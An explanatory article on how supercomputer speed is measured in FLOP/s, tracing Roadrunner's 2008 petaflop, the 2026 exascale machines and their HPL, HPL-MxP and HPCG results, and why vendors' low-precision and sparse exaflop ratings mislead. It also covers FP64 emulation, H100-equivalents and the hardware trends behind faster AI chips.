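# Exascale AI supercomputers and the growth of training compute since 2008

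## Floating-point operations and the first petaflop machine

A supercomputer is a large group of processors that work together on one problem. It is usually rated by the number of arithmetic operations it completes per second. An exascale machine completes at least 10^18 operations per second, or a billion billion. Roadrunner, which IBM built in 2008 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, was the first computer to sustain a thousandth of that speed, or one petaflop. As of late 2026, five machines sustain more than an exaflop on the same test, and the largest AI data centres have much higher ratings by a less strict standard. These ratings must be compared with care because they can refer to easy or demanding arithmetic, and to measured or theoretical speeds.

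### Counting operations

Computers store numbers with fractional parts in a binary version of scientific notation, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent that sets where the point goes (hence "floating point"). One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of work in a job, such as training an AI model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a computer's speed. Everyday usage has "flops" for both, which causes confusion. A machine that runs at one petaflop/s for a day performs 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP. A machine running at one exaflop/s does the same work in about 86 seconds.

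Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18), zetta (10^21). According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, a person doing one calculation a second would need more than 31,000 years to match one second of a teraflop machine's work. Matching a petaflop machine would therefore take about 31 million years. Kerbyson's 2008 talk on the new computer, *Driving a Hybrid in the Fast-lane*, listed the prefixes up to exa and labelled 10^21 "Don't mattera-flops".

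A number's format sets how many bits hold it. Scientists mostly use FP64, which has 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. FP32, or single precision, has 32 bits. AI work uses even smaller formats. BF16 has 16 bits and covers about the same range of sizes as FP32, but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP8 has 8 bits, and FP4 has 4, so FP4 can distinguish at most sixteen values. A chip can usually perform more operations a second in a smaller format, because circuits that multiply short numbers take up much less silicon, and short numbers need less memory and less time to move. By Kerbyson's figures, Roadrunner had a top speed of 1.38 petaflop/s in FP64 and 2.91 in FP32 on the same hardware.

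### Peak speed, sustained speed and the Linpack test

Both of those figures are peak performance, the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every tick of the clock. Peak performance can be calculated without running the machine. TOP500, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993, gives an example in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An Intel Itanium 2 chip that runs at 1.5 billion ticks a second and does four operations per tick has a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. TOP500 likens the peak to a speed of light for the machine, because no program can exceed it. Sustained performance is the speed measured on an actual program, and it is always lower because arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

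For its ranking TOP500 uses a program called High Performance Linpack, or HPL. The task is to solve a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, the kind that schoolchildren meet with n = 2. The system is dense, meaning that almost every unknown appears in almost every equation, and the program fills it with random coefficients. The method is the classroom one too. The computer subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, repeats this until one unknown remains, and then substitutes back. (At each step it picks the equation with the largest available coefficient to divide by, which keeps rounding errors small. Mathematicians call the whole procedure LU factorization with partial pivoting.)

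Solving n linear equations by elimination is a good yardstick because anyone can calculate the number of operations beforehand. When k unknowns remain, the elimination step updates about k² coefficients, and each update takes one multiplication and one subtraction, which counts as an addition. Adding up 2k² for k from n down to 1 gives about 2/3 n³ operations, plus a remainder that grows only as n². The operators time the run and divide that count by the seconds it took.

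TOP500's *Roadrunner* page lists n as 2,249,343 for a later run at 1.042 petaflop/s. Two-thirds of n cubed is 7.6×10^18 FLOP, which takes 7,280 seconds at that speed, a little over two hours. The table of coefficients alone, at 8 bytes each, fills some 40 terabytes of memory.

The division gives a fair speed only if the computer performs all the operations the formula counts. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore rules out Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because crediting it with the full 2/3 n³ would inflate the speed. The rules also require 64-bit arithmetic throughout, which forbids computing a rough answer in a smaller format and then refining it.

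HPL is still an easy test for computers. It performs on the order of n³ operations on only n² numbers, so each number fetched from memory is used many times and the arithmetic units rarely wait for data. TOP500 concedes that its figure does not reflect the overall performance of a system, "as no single number ever can". Kerbyson reported that VPIC, a plasma-physics program, sustained 0.374 petaflop/s on Roadrunner, which he considered a success. VPIC uses single precision, and its speed was about 13 per cent of Roadrunner's single-precision peak of 2.91 petaflop/s.

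### Training and accelerators

Training an AI model also consists mostly of dense matrix arithmetic. A language model is in effect a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. There can be hundreds of billions of them, arranged in matrices (rectangular tables). Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by one matrix after another, with some simpler steps in between, to predict the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the same matrices to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next batch of text. A matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns requires about a million multiplications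 and a million additions per token in the prediction step alone. A large model has many matrices, most of them bigger, and processes trillions of tokens during training. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP.

Training tolerates more rounding error than HPL. An engineer solving equations may need an answer correct to ten digits. Training adjusts each parameter repeatedly, so later updates can correct small errors, and much of the arithmetic can run in BF16 or lower precision.

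Both jobs suit an accelerator, a chip built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. An ordinary processor devotes much of its silicon to running a single stream of unpredictable instructions quickly. An accelerator instead uses most of that space for arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, because drawing a video-game scene also means repeating simple arithmetic across many points. Google's TPUs are accelerators for AI. An accelerator usually depends on an ordinary processor to run the operating system and assign work, and in 2008 it was far from obvious that one could build a leading supercomputer that way.

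### Roadrunner

The United States had stopped underground nuclear tests, so the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, relied on simulation to judge whether they would still work. It commissioned Roadrunner chiefly to run these simulations. The first stage was a conventional cluster of AMD Opteron processors, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* fact sheet describes almost a year of classified weapons work on it before the accelerators were added. The accelerators were an option in the contract, which the laboratory exercised after two outside assessments in October 2007 that considered, among other things, whether anyone could adapt the existing programs. The whole project cost about $120 million.

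The accelerator was the PowerXCell 8i, IBM's improved version of the Cell chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. A Cell has one ordinary core and eight small cores mainly for arithmetic on short rows of numbers. Games need only single precision, and the console's chip reached only about 14 gigaflop/s in FP64. IBM raised that to 102.4 gigaflop/s and increased the memory limit from 2 gigabytes to 16. The popular description of Roadrunner as built from PlayStation chips is therefore a bit unfair, and Kerbyson noted on his slide that the two chips were not the same.

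Each of the 3,060 nodes (a node is roughly one computer within the cluster) held two dual-core Opterons and four PowerXCell chips, one for every Opteron core. Each PowerXCell chip had eight small cores, which together could perform 8 × 4 operations per tick × 3.2 billion ticks a second, or 102.4 gigaflop/s, and an ordinary core that added 6.4. The four chips in a node therefore contributed 435.2 gigaflop/s and the Opterons another 14.4, for a total of 449.6. Multiplying by 3,060 nodes gives the machine's peak of 1.376 petaflop/s.

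The June 2008 list gave Roadrunner a peak of 1,375.78 teraflop/s and a measured speed of 1,026 teraflop/s (TOP500, 2008). Some accounts give a peak of 1.7 petaflop/s, which probably comes from an earlier plan. In *Roadrunner*, Turner (2007) showed a design with 16,560 Cell processors that would supply about 1.7 petaflop/s by themselves, but IBM never built the machine at that size. The TOP500 figure is preferable because it matches the hardware that ran the test. By November 2008 the machine had grown slightly, to a peak of 1.457 petaflop/s and a measured speed of 1.105 petaflop/s, so sources that give these higher numbers are correct for the later date.

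The record run took place at IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie, New York. A memory module failed during the first attempt, and on the second the technicians found that they had set too small a problem. By IBM's account, the run succeeded late in the evening of 25 May, when only two technicians were left to read the result. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the time as 3:30 the next morning. The best result to that date, 1.026 petaflop/s, was 74.5 per cent of the machine's peak.

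Roadrunner drew 2.35 megawatts while it did this. The previous record holder, IBM's BlueGene/L, drew nearly the same power and ran less than half as fast. Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a better comparison because it reached the same 1.38 petaflop/s peak in 2008 using only Opterons. Swaminarayan (2010) calculated in *Roadrunner Lessons Learned* that Jaguar needed six times as many nodes and three times the power. *Trainblazing with roadrunner* (2009), an article from Los Alamos, put the difference in electricity costs at millions of dollars a year.

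### Hard to program

The design that saved electricity also made the machine harder to program. A program that used the whole machine consisted of three programs, one for the Opterons, one for the ordinary core in each Cell and one for the eight small cores. Each had its own compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for a chip). Turner warned in 2007 that no compiler setting would "just use the Cells". Programmers had to find the parts of their code that took the most time and rewrite them.

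Each small core could work directly only on its own 256 kilobytes of memory, which had to hold both instructions and data. Most processors copy data in and out of such fast memory automatically. On the Cell, the programmer had to schedule every transfer, and nothing stopped one region of memory from growing into another, as Linux Journal's *Overcoming the Challenges of Developing Programs for the Cell Processor* explained. Messages between Cells in different nodes were also slow, because they had to go up to the local Opteron, across the network to the other Opteron and down to the other Cell. That took about 8.8 microseconds, compared with 2.2 for the hop between the Opterons alone. Even HPL, a very regular program, needed a special version. *Programming the Linpack benchmark for Roadrunner* lists the division of labour between the two kinds of chip and the differences in their data formats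 among the difficulties.

A team could avoid this work by running its old code on the Opterons alone, but the Cells supplied 96 per cent of Roadrunner's peak performance. Swaminarayan calculated that code reaching a respectable 20 per cent of the Opterons' peak used only 0.8 per cent of the whole machine's.

For projects that rewrote their programs, the comparison was between one Opteron core with its Cell and the Opteron core alone. The pair had thirty times the theoretical arithmetic speed. The plasma, molecular-dynamics and cosmology programs ran two to five times faster, a simulation of nanowires 9.5 times, and one turbulence code 16 to 20 times. All but the turbulence code sped up by less than 9.6 times, the ratio in memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chips can fetch data). Seven projects are a small sample, but the pattern fits programs that spent much of their time waiting for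 memory. The results also cover only the ports that worked. One team that wanted to simulate how bacteria break down cellulose gave up because it lacked speed and staff.

### Retirement and influence

Roadrunner led the TOP500 from June 2008 to June 2009, and Los Alamos shut it down on 31 March 2013, when it was still the 22nd fastest computer in the world. While in service, it helped weapons scientists address a long-standing gap in their understanding of how energy flows in a warhead, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *End of the road for Roadrunner* (2013). In its first months it also ran open science projects, including studies of HIV's family tree and an early simulation of the brain's visual system.

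*End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer* (Bryan, 2013) reported that Roadrunner was shut down because something smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy efficient had replaced it. The energy claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for Cielo, a Cray with ordinary x86 processors that took over some of Roadrunner's work. According to *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* (Feldman, 2013), Cielo delivered about 1.4 petaflop/s and drew nearly 4 megawatts. It therefore used more power than Roadrunner for about the same speed. Its advantage was that it was far easier to program. Feldman also points to the PowerXCell line's lack of a future, which seems to be the decisive reason. IBM had reportedly cancelled the next chip in 2009, and few laboratories will keep rewriting their software for a processor without a successor.

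Roadrunner's hybrid design, which paired ordinary processors with accelerators, outlasted the chip it used. Nvidia had begun selling GPUs for general computing in 2006, with programming tools called CUDA, and by 2013 every supercomputer maker sold hybrid machines. Roadrunner doesn't deserve credit for this, since the GPUs were coming anyway, but it proved at full scale, despite considerable doubt, that a hybrid could take first place and do useful work. In 2010 Swaminarayan argued that the exascale designs then on paper were all "Roadrunner-like", with many low-power cores, very little memory for each, and performance per watt as the main goal. He expected them to reach about 50 gigaflop/s per watt, more than a hundred times Roadrunner's 0.44.

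## How a machine gets its rating in exaflops

Engineers calculate a machine's peak today in the same way that IBM calculated Roadrunner's:

peak FLOP/s = chips × arithmetic units per chip × operations per unit per tick × ticks per second

Lux, a computer that AMD and the US Department of Energy installed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2026, is a good example because its published ratings cover several number formats. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the machine, says it has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators in over 500 nodes.

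### From one chip to the whole machine

AMD lists 256 compute units on each MI355X and a top clock rate of 2.4 billion ticks a second. A compute unit is a block of circuitry with its own arithmetic units. Each one completes 128 FP64 operations per tick, according to AMD's white paper on the chip's design. Each of its 64 FP64 lanes can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, called a fused multiply-add, which the industry counts as two operations. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* counts the chip's FP32 operations the same way, so 128 lanes give 256 operations. The convention suits HPL and AI training, which consist mostly of multiplications followed by additions. A program that only added numbers could reach at most half the rated speed.

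One chip therefore peaks at 256 × 128 × 2.4×10^9 = 7.86×10^13 FLOP/s, or 78.6 teraflop/s. OLCF rates Lux at 317 petaflop/s in FP64, which corresponds to about 4,032 chips, or 504 eight-chip nodes.

The clock rate is the least certain number in the formula. AMD uses the chip's highest speed, but a chip under heavy load may slow down to stay within its power limit. For ordinary processors, the calculated peak can instead be too low. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list uses the advertised clock rate, although some processors can run faster, and TOP500 tells readers to allow for this when they calculate a system's efficiency. For LineShine, the Chinese machine that ranked first on that list, the formula gives exactly TOP500's figure: 13,789,440 cores × 128 operations per tick × 1.55 billion ticks a second = 2.736 exaflop/s.

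Lux entered the November 2026 list in 14th place with a measured 220.79 petaflop/s on HPL, 70 per cent of its FP64 peak. Among the five exascale machines, this share ranges from 51 per cent for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, to 82 per cent for JUPITER Booster in Germany. These differences can change the ranking. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher FP64 peak than LineShine (2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74), but LineShine ranks first because it reaches 80 per cent of its peak on HPL, compared with 64 per cent for El Capitan.

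LineShine's run was also much larger than Roadrunner's, which solved some two million equations in about two hours. Dongarra (2026) reports in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that LineShine solved 37,647,359. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, so the run required 3.56×10^22 FLOP, which takes four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. The coefficients alone fill 11 petabytes, most of the machine's memory.

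### Smaller formats and skipped zeros

The figures above are for FP64. Lux's other ratings are based on the same chips and clock but more operations per tick. In FP8, for example, each compute unit completes 8,192 operations per tick, according to a Tom's Hardware report on an AMD engineer's talk. The table applies the formula to each format, with 4,032 chips.

| Format | Operations per tick in each compute unit | Peak of one chip | Peak of Lux | Multiple of Lux's HPL score |
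|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 128 | 78.6 teraflop/s | 0.317 exaflop/s | 1.4 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 4,096 | 2.52 petaflop/s | 10.1 exaflop/s | 46 |
| FP8 | 8,192 | 5.03 petaflop/s | 20.3 exaflop/s | 92 |
| FP4 | 16,384 | 10.07 petaflop/s | 40.6 exaflop/s | 184 |
| FP4, counting skipped zeros | 32,768 | 20.13 petaflop/s | 81.2 exaflop/s | 368 |

OLCF lists the machine's speed as 20 exaflop/s in FP8 and 40 exaflop/s in FP4. The FP4 figure is about 180 times the machine's HPL result. Most of that gap comes from the number format. An FP4 number is a sixteenth as long as an FP64 number, but the chip handles 128 times as many per clock cycle because AMD gave much more of its matrix circuitry to the short formats. The rest is because the FP4 figure is theoretical and the HPL result was measured. According to OLCF, FP64 is for simulation, FP8 is for training AI models and FP4 is for inference (running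 a finished model), so the 40 exaflop/s figure doesn't describe training.

The last row of the table depends on a feature called structured sparsity. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. Searching for zeros in arbitrary positions would take more time than it saved, so the hardware requires a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Software stores the other two values and their positions, and the chip performs two multiplications instead of four. The manufacturer still counts all four, which doubles the rating.

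TOP500 bars Strassen's method from HPL so that a machine's rating doesn't include operations it never performed. Sparse ratings do include such operations. A developer can reach the sparse speed only by forcing half of a model's parameters to zero in the required pattern and checking that the model still works. Developers generally train large models without doing this, so the "dense" rating, which counts only operations that the chip performs, is the better guide to training. OLCF's ratings for Lux are dense, but many vendors' headline numbers are sparse.

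### Measuring speed in low precision

A machine's peak in FP8 or FP4 is calculated by multiplication rather than measured. The closest thing to a standard measurement is HPL-MxP. Under its *Rules*, a machine must solve a dense system of equations to 64-bit accuracy, but unlike in HPL, it may do the elimination in a lower-precision format and then correct the answer.

The repair works even when the first answer is poor. Suppose a computer has to solve 7x = 10 but stores 1/7 as 0.14. Its first answer is 10 × 0.14 = 1.4. The exact product 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, which is 0.2 short of 10. Multiplying this shortfall by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.028, which brings the answer to 1.428. Another round gives 1.42856, and the true value is 1.428571... Each round cuts the error about fiftyfold, even though the multiplier stays at 0.14, because the computer calculates the shortfall accurately. With millions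 of equations, the computer uses the result of the low-precision elimination in place of 0.14. HPL-MxP uses a more elaborate procedure called GMRES, which combines successive corrections and works better from a rough start.

Each round of checking and correcting the solution to n equations takes only about 4n² operations. For ten million equations, that is 4×10^14 operations, compared with 6.7×10^20 for the elimination, so nearly all the work runs at low-precision speed. The score is the usual HPL operation count divided by the total time.

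The equations are also less sensitive to rounding errors than HPL's, because the program gives extra weight to the entries on the diagonal of the matrix. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) examines how this scaling affects the accuracy of the solution. A more serious weakness is that a team can raise its score by choosing a shorter number format. Moving the elimination from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the speed on most accelerators, though the machine solves the same equations to the same accuracy. FP8 submissions began to appear in late 2025, and the organisers then made 16 bits the minimum.

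HPCG, short for High Performance Conjugate Gradient, tests the opposite quality. Its equations resemble those of a physical simulation, such as heat spreading through a block of metal. Each point in the block affects only its immediate neighbours, so nearly all the coefficients are zero. The program stores only the others, and operations on zeros don't count towards the score. It repeatedly improves a guess at the solution, each time fetching every stored coefficient and using it for about one multiplication and one addition.

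Memory is the bottleneck on the HPCG benchmark. An MI355X can fetch 8 terabytes a second, or 10^12 numbers in FP64. At two operations per number, the chip can do only about 2 teraflop/s, or 2.5 per cent of its peak. Real machines do worse because they also have to fetch other data and exchange values over the network. El Capitan reaches 0.6 per cent of its peak on HPCG. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on HPL but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking, at 3 per cent of its peak. Its chips have modest arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth.

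These are the June 2026 results, in exaflop/s, for the four fastest machines, from TOP500's lists and its announcement, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | FP64 peak | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 0.0220 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 0.0174 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 0.0141 |
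| Aurora | 1.980 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 0.0056 |

No machine on the HPCG list reaches 3 per cent of an exaflop, so exascale computing arguably doesn't yet exist for simulations limited by memory.

### Why LineShine gains only 3.6 times

LineShine ranks first on HPL and HPCG and fourth on HPL-MxP. TOP500 attributes its small gain from HPL to HPL-MxP, a factor of 3.6, to the machine's lack of accelerators. That explanation is true but a little indirect, because LineShine's processors have their own matrix units, and the gain depends on how much faster those units run in a shorter number format. Dongarra's report gives the processor's peak as 60.3 teraflop/s in FP64, 120.6 in FP32 and 241.2 in FP16. The FP16 peak is only four times the FP64 peak, so LineShine, which ran HPL-MxP in FP16, gained close to the most it could.

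On an MI355X, switching from FP64 to FP16 raises peak performance 32-fold. In practice, SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia B200 accelerators, scored only 0.135 exaflop/s on HPL but about 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which is 24.4 times faster. The ratio between the two scores reflects which formats the chip's designers chose to favour. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* calls LineShine a genuine champion in double precision but not a leading machine for AI training, and the ratio supports this.

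### Vendors' exaflops

In 2023 Nvidia announced the DGX GH200, a system of 256 linked chips, as a one-exaflop supercomputer. AIwire's *Nvidia Announces ‘1 Exaflops’ AI Supercomputer with 256 Grace-Hopper Superchips* reports that this rating is for FP8 and that the system would do nearly 9 petaflop/s in FP64, less than a hundredth as much. The FP8 rating also assumes sparsity, which means it counts multiplications by zero that the chips skip. That is 3.9 petaflop/s per chip, and Nvidia rates the H100 GPU, on which the chip is based, at 3.96 petaflop/s in FP8 with sparsity and 1.98 without. Without sparsity, the DGX GH200's FP8 rating would be about half an exaflop.

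Two years later Nvidia presented the GB200 NVL72, with 72 GPUs, as the first single rack to reach an exaflop. In a guest column for VentureBeat, Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, compared it with Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that passed an exaflop in 2022 with 74 racks. He concluded that performance density had risen about 73-fold in three years. He also pointed out that Nvidia's figure used 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic while Frontier's used 64-bit. This difference largely invalidates the comparison. Nvidia rates each GPU in the rack at 20 petaflop/s in FP4 with sparsity, or 1.44 exaflop/s for all 72. Without sparsity, or in FP8 with it, the rack peaks at 0.72 exaflop/s. In FP64, the format used to rate Frontier, Nvidia's rack peaks at about 3 petaflop/s, compared with about 28 for a Frontier rack, which is larger.

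When Google announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025, it claimed that a full pod of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then first on the TOP500. The pod's rating of 42.5 exaflop/s, or 4.6 petaflop/s per chip, was its theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). Google compared this with El Capitan's HPL score at the time, about 1.7 exaflop/s, which is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

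The peak formula gives a figure for El Capitan that can be compared directly with the Ironwood pod's. El Capitan's core count on the June 2026 list corresponds to 45,000 of AMD's MI300A chips. Each chip has 228 compute units, and each unit completes 4,096 FP8 operations per tick, at 2.1 billion ticks a second. That gives El Capitan a peak of 88 exaflop/s, about twice the pod's rating, so the factor of 24 between the two machines came entirely from mixing units of measurement. This doesn't show that El Capitan would train a model faster, since Google designed the pod's network and software for training and Livermore's machine has other uses.

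Government laboratories make similar claims. In October 2025 Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge, told Reuters that Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Lux's HPL score turned out to be about an eighth of El Capitan's, and its FP8 peak is less than a quarter of El Capitan's. Lux's FP4 peak is 2.4 times El Capitan's measured HPL-MxP score, which is closer to three, but this comparison repeats Google's mistake. Streiffer may have had another measure in mind, or expected a larger machine.

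### Whether FP64 is the right standard

Specialists who use "exascale" in its older sense, which refers to FP64 speed, don't count any of the vendors' systems as exascale, and they rate the DGX GH200 at 9 petaflops. But AI training doesn't need FP64, so an HPL score is a poor guide to how fast a machine can train a model. HPL-MxP's organisers say that machine learning achieves the desired results with 32-bit numbers and shorter ones. The dense BF16 or FP8 peak is a better starting point, though how well training works in these formats is a separate matter. Exaflops figures should still be quoted with their format, and a speed in one format shouldn't be divided by a speed in another.

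Scientific users still want FP64, and low-precision hardware can provide it using the principle of long multiplication. A person who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. They calculate four small products (12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78), shift each to the correct place, and add them to get the exact answer, 7,006,652.

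The Ozaki scheme, named after one of the mathematicians who devised it, does the same with whole matrices. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits. An 8-bit integer unit can take 7 of them at a time, plus a sign, so the software cuts each matrix into eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 low-precision multiplications. Many of the products are too small to affect the result, so the software skips them and does only 36. The chip adds up the integer products without rounding error, and the software then combines them.

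Emulation replaces one FP64 matrix multiplication with 36 multiplications in 8-bit integers, but an MI355X does 8-bit integer arithmetic 64 times as fast as FP64. At 5.03×10^15 integer operations a second, the chip would reach about 140 teraflop/s of emulated FP64, compared with 78.6 from its FP64 circuits. Slicing and recombining the matrices takes time, which reduces that advantage. Chips with weaker FP64 circuits stand to gain more, and Nvidia has added this kind of emulation to its mathematics software.

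The method puts all the numbers in a row on one scale, so very small values beside very large ones lose digits unless the software adds more slices. It speeds up only matrix multiplication, so it doesn't help programs limited by memory speed. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision", meaning FP64 computed in dedicated circuits, for Discovery, the larger machine that will follow Lux at Oak Ridge in 2028.

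It is less clear whether an emulated run should count for the TOP500. HPL's ban on refining a rough answer doesn't apply, because each matrix product comes out at close to full precision the first time. The run still fails a strict reading of the 64-bit rule, since the hardware never performs a 64-bit multiplication, but it passes a looser reading because the program gets a 64-bit result for each operation that HPL counts. The rules were written to prevent other shortcuts and don't address this one. HPL-MxP doesn't settle the question either, because it ranks low-precision hardware separately.

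### The H100-equivalent

Most large AI data centres have no HPL score, and they contain a mixture of chips rated in different number formats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore measures their capacity in units of one chip, the Nvidia H100. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, but doesn't specify a number format.

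Omitting the number format makes little difference for most recent chips, provided that the format is BF16 or FP8. An H100 peaks at 0.99 petaflop/s in BF16 and 1.98 in FP8, both dense. An MI355X peaks at 2.52 and 5.03, so it counts as about 2.5 H100s in either format, and Lux counts as about 10,000. FP4 would distort the conversion because an H100 has no FP4 circuits. Comparing the MI355X's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed would double Lux's count to about 20,000. In FP64, where an H100's matrix units reach 67 teraflop/s, an MI355X would count as only 1.2 H100s.

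The figures for whole sites are even less certain because Epoch AI estimates many of them from the outside. Its staff measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, infer how much electricity the site can use, and check the result against permits and company statements. They then estimate the computing capacity from the power and the type of chip. By November 2026 they put the combined capacity of the two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at 2.12 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). At 0.99 petaflop/s per H100-equivalent, their dense peak is about 2.1 zettaflop/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8.

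## What made chips and clusters faster

Roadrunner's Cell chips ran at 3.2 GHz, or 3.2 billion clock cycles a second. Later accelerators do more than a thousand times as much arithmetic at lower clock rates. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 runs at about 1.5 GHz and its A100 of 2020 at about 1.4 GHz, judging by their core counts and rated speeds. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of the gain in speed came from raising clock rates, until chips became too hot. The gains since 2008 have come from doing more in each cycle.

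### The end of rising clock speeds

A transistor is a switch, and each time it flips it charges or discharges a tiny electrical store. The power this takes is

power = C × V² × F

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the switch and its wiring hold at a given voltage), V is the voltage and F is the clock rate. For decades each new generation of transistors was about 30 per cent smaller in length and width. That cut C and V by about 30 per cent each and let F rise by about 40 per cent. The power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the whole chip ran 40 per cent faster on the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it in 1974.

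Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly because chipmakers could no longer lower the supply voltage. The supply has to stay well above the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, and lowering that threshold steeply increases the current that leaks when the transistor should be off. Horowitz (2014) dates the end of rapid clock scaling to the early 2000s and adds that processors had reached about 100 watts, the most heat that a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet enough for an office could remove.

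If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink multiplies the power per transistor by 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Even if the clock rate stays the same, the chip's power rises by 40 per cent. Manufacturers responded by reducing clock rates and putting several processors on each chip. Clock rates have had a practical ceiling of around 4 GHz since 2006, according to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

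Several slow processors can also do more work per watt than one fast one. Two processors at half the clock rate complete the same number of operations, and a slower circuit can work at a lower voltage. Power varies with the square of the voltage, so if the voltage falls by a fifth, the pair uses 36 per cent less power than the single fast processor.

Adding processors only helps if the program's work can be divided among them. By Amdahl's law, if 5 per cent of the work must run in sequence, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster. Hennessy (2020) lists this law among the reasons why the "easy" multicore era ended. Matrix multiplication mostly avoids this limit, because a computer can work out each entry of the result without waiting for the others. The Cell's eight small cores together completed 64 single-precision operations per clock cycle, while the V100's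 5,120 ordinary arithmetic cores complete 10,240.

### Matrix units

The V100 also had 640 matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. To find one entry in the product of two matrices, a computer multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the results. An ordinary core does one of these multiplications and one addition at a time. A matrix unit does all the multiplications for a small block from each matrix and adds the results to a running total in a single operation, as Zhang's *A100 white paper* describes.

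The V100's rated speed implies that each matrix unit multiplies blocks of four rows and four columns. Dividing 125 teraflop/s by 640 units and 1.53 billion ticks a second gives 128 operations per unit per tick, or 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Multiplying two 4×4 blocks takes exactly that many, because the result has 16 entries and each needs four multiplications. Together, the matrix units complete eight times as many operations per tick as the chip's ordinary cores do in FP32.

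A matrix unit multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks loads their 32 numbers once and uses each number four times. Separate cores doing the same 64 multiplications would load 128 numbers, two for each multiplication. The advantage grows with the size of the blocks, because two n × n blocks hold 2n² numbers but require n³ multiplications, so each number is used n times. Loading numbers and reading instructions both take wiring and energy. A matrix unit does less of both, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic.

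According to Nvidia, the A100's ordinary cores reach 78 teraflop/s in FP16 and its matrix units reach 312. Nvidia had enlarged the matrix units since the V100. Slides from ALCF (2021), Argonne's supercomputing centre, list 80 clusters of cores on the V100 and 108 on the A100, so the matrix arithmetic in each cluster doubled from 1,024 operations per tick to 2,048. Matrix units can only multiply matrices, so any other work runs on the ordinary cores.

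### Why fewer bits run faster

Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. A binary multiplier works in much the same way. Each single-digit product needs one small logic gate, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² of these gates, plus a similar number of adders to combine the results. The circuit's area therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, and halving the digits cuts the area to about a quarter.

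To multiply two numbers in scientific notation, the chip multiplies their significant digits and adds their exponents. Only the significant digits go through the multiplication circuit, and adding the exponents takes far less circuitry.

| Format | Significant bits | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
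| FP8 (more precise version) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

By this count, one FP64 multiplier takes the space of about 23 FP16 multipliers or 700 FP4 ones.

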